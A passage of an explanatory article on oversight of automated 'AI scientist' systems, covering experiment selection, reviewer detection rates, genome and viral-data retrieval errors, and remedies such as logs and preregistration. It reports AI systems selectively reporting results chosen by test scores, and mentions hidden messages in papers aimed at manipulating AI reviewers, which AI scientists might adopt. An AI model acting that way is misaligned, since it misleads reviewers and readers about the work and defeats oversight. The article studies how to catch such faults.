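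The clearest fault was selective reporting. Machine learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train a method on the first, compare versions of it on the second (the validation data), and use the third (the test data) only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. This change would not affect a sound procedure for choosing an experiment. After the reversal, The AI Scientist chose the experiment with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0%. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

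Choosing the method with the highest test score can make luck look like progress. Suppose a system tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 72.7%. A paper that reports only that score will show an improvement of nearly three percentage points that doesn't exist.

The study covers only two systems in one field, and both ran on models that are now old. Newer models might follow instructions about data and scoring more faithfully. But the selective reporting came partly from the design of the software, which shows test scores to the component that chooses between experiments. A better language model might not use those scores to choose, but developers could rule this out by withholding them until the end.

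### Checking the paper or the whole record

Luo and colleagues then tested how easily a reviewer could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 research projects, half of them with the fault. The reviewer, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone, and then from the paper together with the code and a log of the run.

| Fault | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts from the paper, log and code |
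|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless. This is good evidence for the team's recommendation that journals and conferences require the code and logs of automated research. The experiment did not include human reviewers. They might notice more in a paper, but they can't see discarded experiments that it omits either.

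Even with the full record, the reviewer caught only 78% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 automated papers have a particular fault. The reviewer would flag 78 of those and 270 of the others, so only 22% of the flagged papers would have the fault. Screening would still be useful, because about 3% of the papers that passed would have the fault, compared with 10% of all the papers, but people would have to investigate the 348 flagged papers.

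Real faults may also be harder to find than the ones in this test. The team had planted some of the rarer faults by hand, and the reviewer had instructions on what to look for, which would not exist for an unfamiliar fault.

### The wrong address in the genome

A sound procedure still gives a wrong answer if an agent applies it to the wrong data. Luebbert gives the example of an agent that retrieves coordinates from the wrong genome build. A build is one version of the reference genome, the standard sequence that biologists use to locate genes. A gene's coordinates are its position on a chromosome, counted in DNA letters from one end. When researchers fill a gap or correct an error in the sequence, the coordinates beyond that point change.

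The gene BRCA1, for instance, starts about 41.2 million letters along chromosome 17 in the 2009 build of the human genome, and about 43 million letters along in the 2013 build. An agent that looks up the older address in the newer build will read DNA nearly two million letters away from the gene. The software may give no warning, because the address is valid in both builds. If the agent then compares patients' mutations at that address, it will be analyzing the wrong stretch of DNA, even if its statistics are correct.

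VirBench, Luebbert's test of how well agents retrieve viral sequences, has 120 requests covering 40 pathogens. People established the correct number of records for each request. The agents' average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%, and newer models did much better than older ones. Agents often stopped partway through a long list of results or applied a filter wrongly, and they made more errors when a request had more than three or four conditions.

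In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older models, three times with identical instructions for Ebola virus sequences collected from people in Africa between January 1 and June 20, 2014. There were 266, but the model returned 106, 15 and 5. The researchers then used each set to estimate when the viruses had last shared an ancestor, which helps to date the start of an outbreak. The complete set gave January 2014. One of the two smaller sets gave 1922, which any virologist would reject, but the set of 106 gave April 2014, which looks reasonable. A specialist might have caught that error by noticing that the set contained no sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic began.

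The team's retrieval program, gget virus, removed most of these errors without people having to check every result. It runs a request the same way each time and records how it got the result. With it, even the weakest agent's accuracy rose above 90%, repeated attempts nearly always gave the same result, and the choice of model mattered much less.

### Four remedies

Many systems already use one agent to check another. In the Chalmers laboratory, the system compares the robots' instructions with the original hypothesis, and if the instructions fail the check, the agent that wrote them tries again up to three times. This kind of check works well for contradictions and missing details. But a reviewing agent that sees only a finished paper may do little better than guess, as Gemini did. It may also be open to manipulation. Luo and colleagues cite reports of researchers who hid messages in their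 papers to get favourable reviews from AI, and warn that AI scientists could adopt similar tricks.

Complete logs give a reviewer more evidence to check. Brunnsåker and colleagues store every question to the language model and every answer, along with the experimental data. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (2025), Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues promised to release Robin's code, its data and a full record of its agents' steps. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) advertises "auditable artifacts", outputs that a scientist can trace and check.

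Logs are useful only if somebody examines them, and the enzyme search alone took 949 agent sessions. A practical compromise would be to have software search the logs for known faults and have people examine the runs it flags, plus a random sample of the others. The sample would show how much the software misses.

Registering a test in advance deals with selective reporting more directly. Before the run, the system would commit to a dataset, a scoring rule and the number of methods it will try, and an outside body would keep the record. In the example of the 20 equal methods, the paper would have to report all 20 scores, and readers would see that the best was probably lucky. Registration is easy for agents, which can file a plan in seconds. But it can't show that the data are right. An agent could register a plan that uses the wrong genome build and then follow it perfectly. Registration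 also doesn't suit open-ended searches. Claude found the ART repeats on a detour that no plan would have included, so it makes more sense to register afterwards, when somebody wants to test what the enzymes do.

Independent replication can catch errors that all the other checks miss, but laboratory tests, such as those of Claude's protein designs, take weeks. Xu and colleagues treat a result from an automated laboratory as a candidate claim until new, independent evidence confirms it. A second group may repeat the first group's mistake if it gives the same agent the same database, so it should use different data and methods where possible.

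### Dangerous requests and unsafe experiments

People also have to guard against misuse, because a system that helps biologists plan experiments might help someone make a weapon. Google DeepMind says that Co-Scientist was independently tested for misuse in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. The company then built classifiers, programs that flag unethical research goals and reduce the chance that the system will reveal dangerous information. The company doesn't say in its announcement how many dangerous requests the classifiers miss or how many legitimate ones they block. Both figures matter because someone could use research on how a pathogen spreads to cause an outbreak as well as to stop one.

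Preventing accidents requires a separate check, because even a plan with a harmless goal can mix incompatible chemicals. At Chalmers, the laboratory's rules required a person to make this check. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that agents could eventually do it by consulting chemical safety databases and the laboratory's regulations, but they say the methods are still in development. The reviewer in the pitfalls study missed 22% of the faults even with the full record, and an agent checking for safety would need to be much more reliable than that.

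### Will the need for oversight shrink?

Some researchers see most human work in these systems as temporary. Brunnsåker and colleagues say their laboratory needs no intellectual input from people beyond setting its scope and limits, and that better robots and software could in principle take over the remaining manual steps. GPT-4o sometimes confused the direction of an effect when a hypothesis combined several conditions, but they suggest newer models may handle such hypotheses correctly. Luebbert can imagine that agents will very soon handle messy databases so well that tools like gget virus add almost nothing. She would still keep such tools for routine work, because an agent that works out the procedure from scratch each time may be slow, expensive and hard to audit.

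In the protein design campaign, Claude needed little help after the opening prompt, which supports this view for at least one kind of task. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* predicts even better results if experts guide the work and comment on intermediate results, but the campaign did not test this.

Others expect people to keep a permanent role. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin both say a scientist would always be involved. Google DeepMind tells users that they are responsible for any decisions they make using Co-Scientist's output. Developers have legal and commercial reasons to say this whatever their systems can do, so these statements are weak evidence that human involvement is technically necessary.

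King's position falls between the two. Wik reports that King still considers people essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing ethics. But King and his colleague Ievgeniia Tiukova say that AI will assist scientists rather than replace them only "for now", as it takes over more of the routine cycle of forming and testing hypotheses.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate finding errors from deciding what to study and taking responsibility for the results. People should be needed less for finding errors as models improve, and progress on VirBench suggests this can happen quickly. But someone would first have to show that it is safe to stop checking. To be 95% confident that an agent makes errors in fewer than 1% of its analyses, they would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen analyses and find no errors. They would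 have to repeat this for each different kind of analysis, and perhaps for each new model.

The people who pay for research and live with its results have a strong claim to decide what gets studied, even if a future model can predict better than any committee which projects will succeed. Software can already choose questions within limits, as it did when it selected from the 1,933 yeast hypotheses at Chalmers. But whether to spend money on a rare disease or a common one depends on whose needs should come first, as well as on which projects are likely to succeed.

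A journal can demand a correction from an author, and a patient can sue a company, but neither can hold a program to account in the same way. This is one reason a person has to take responsibility for the work. Unless that person can examine the record of what the program did, or have someone independent examine it, they will be responsible for decisions they had no way to check.
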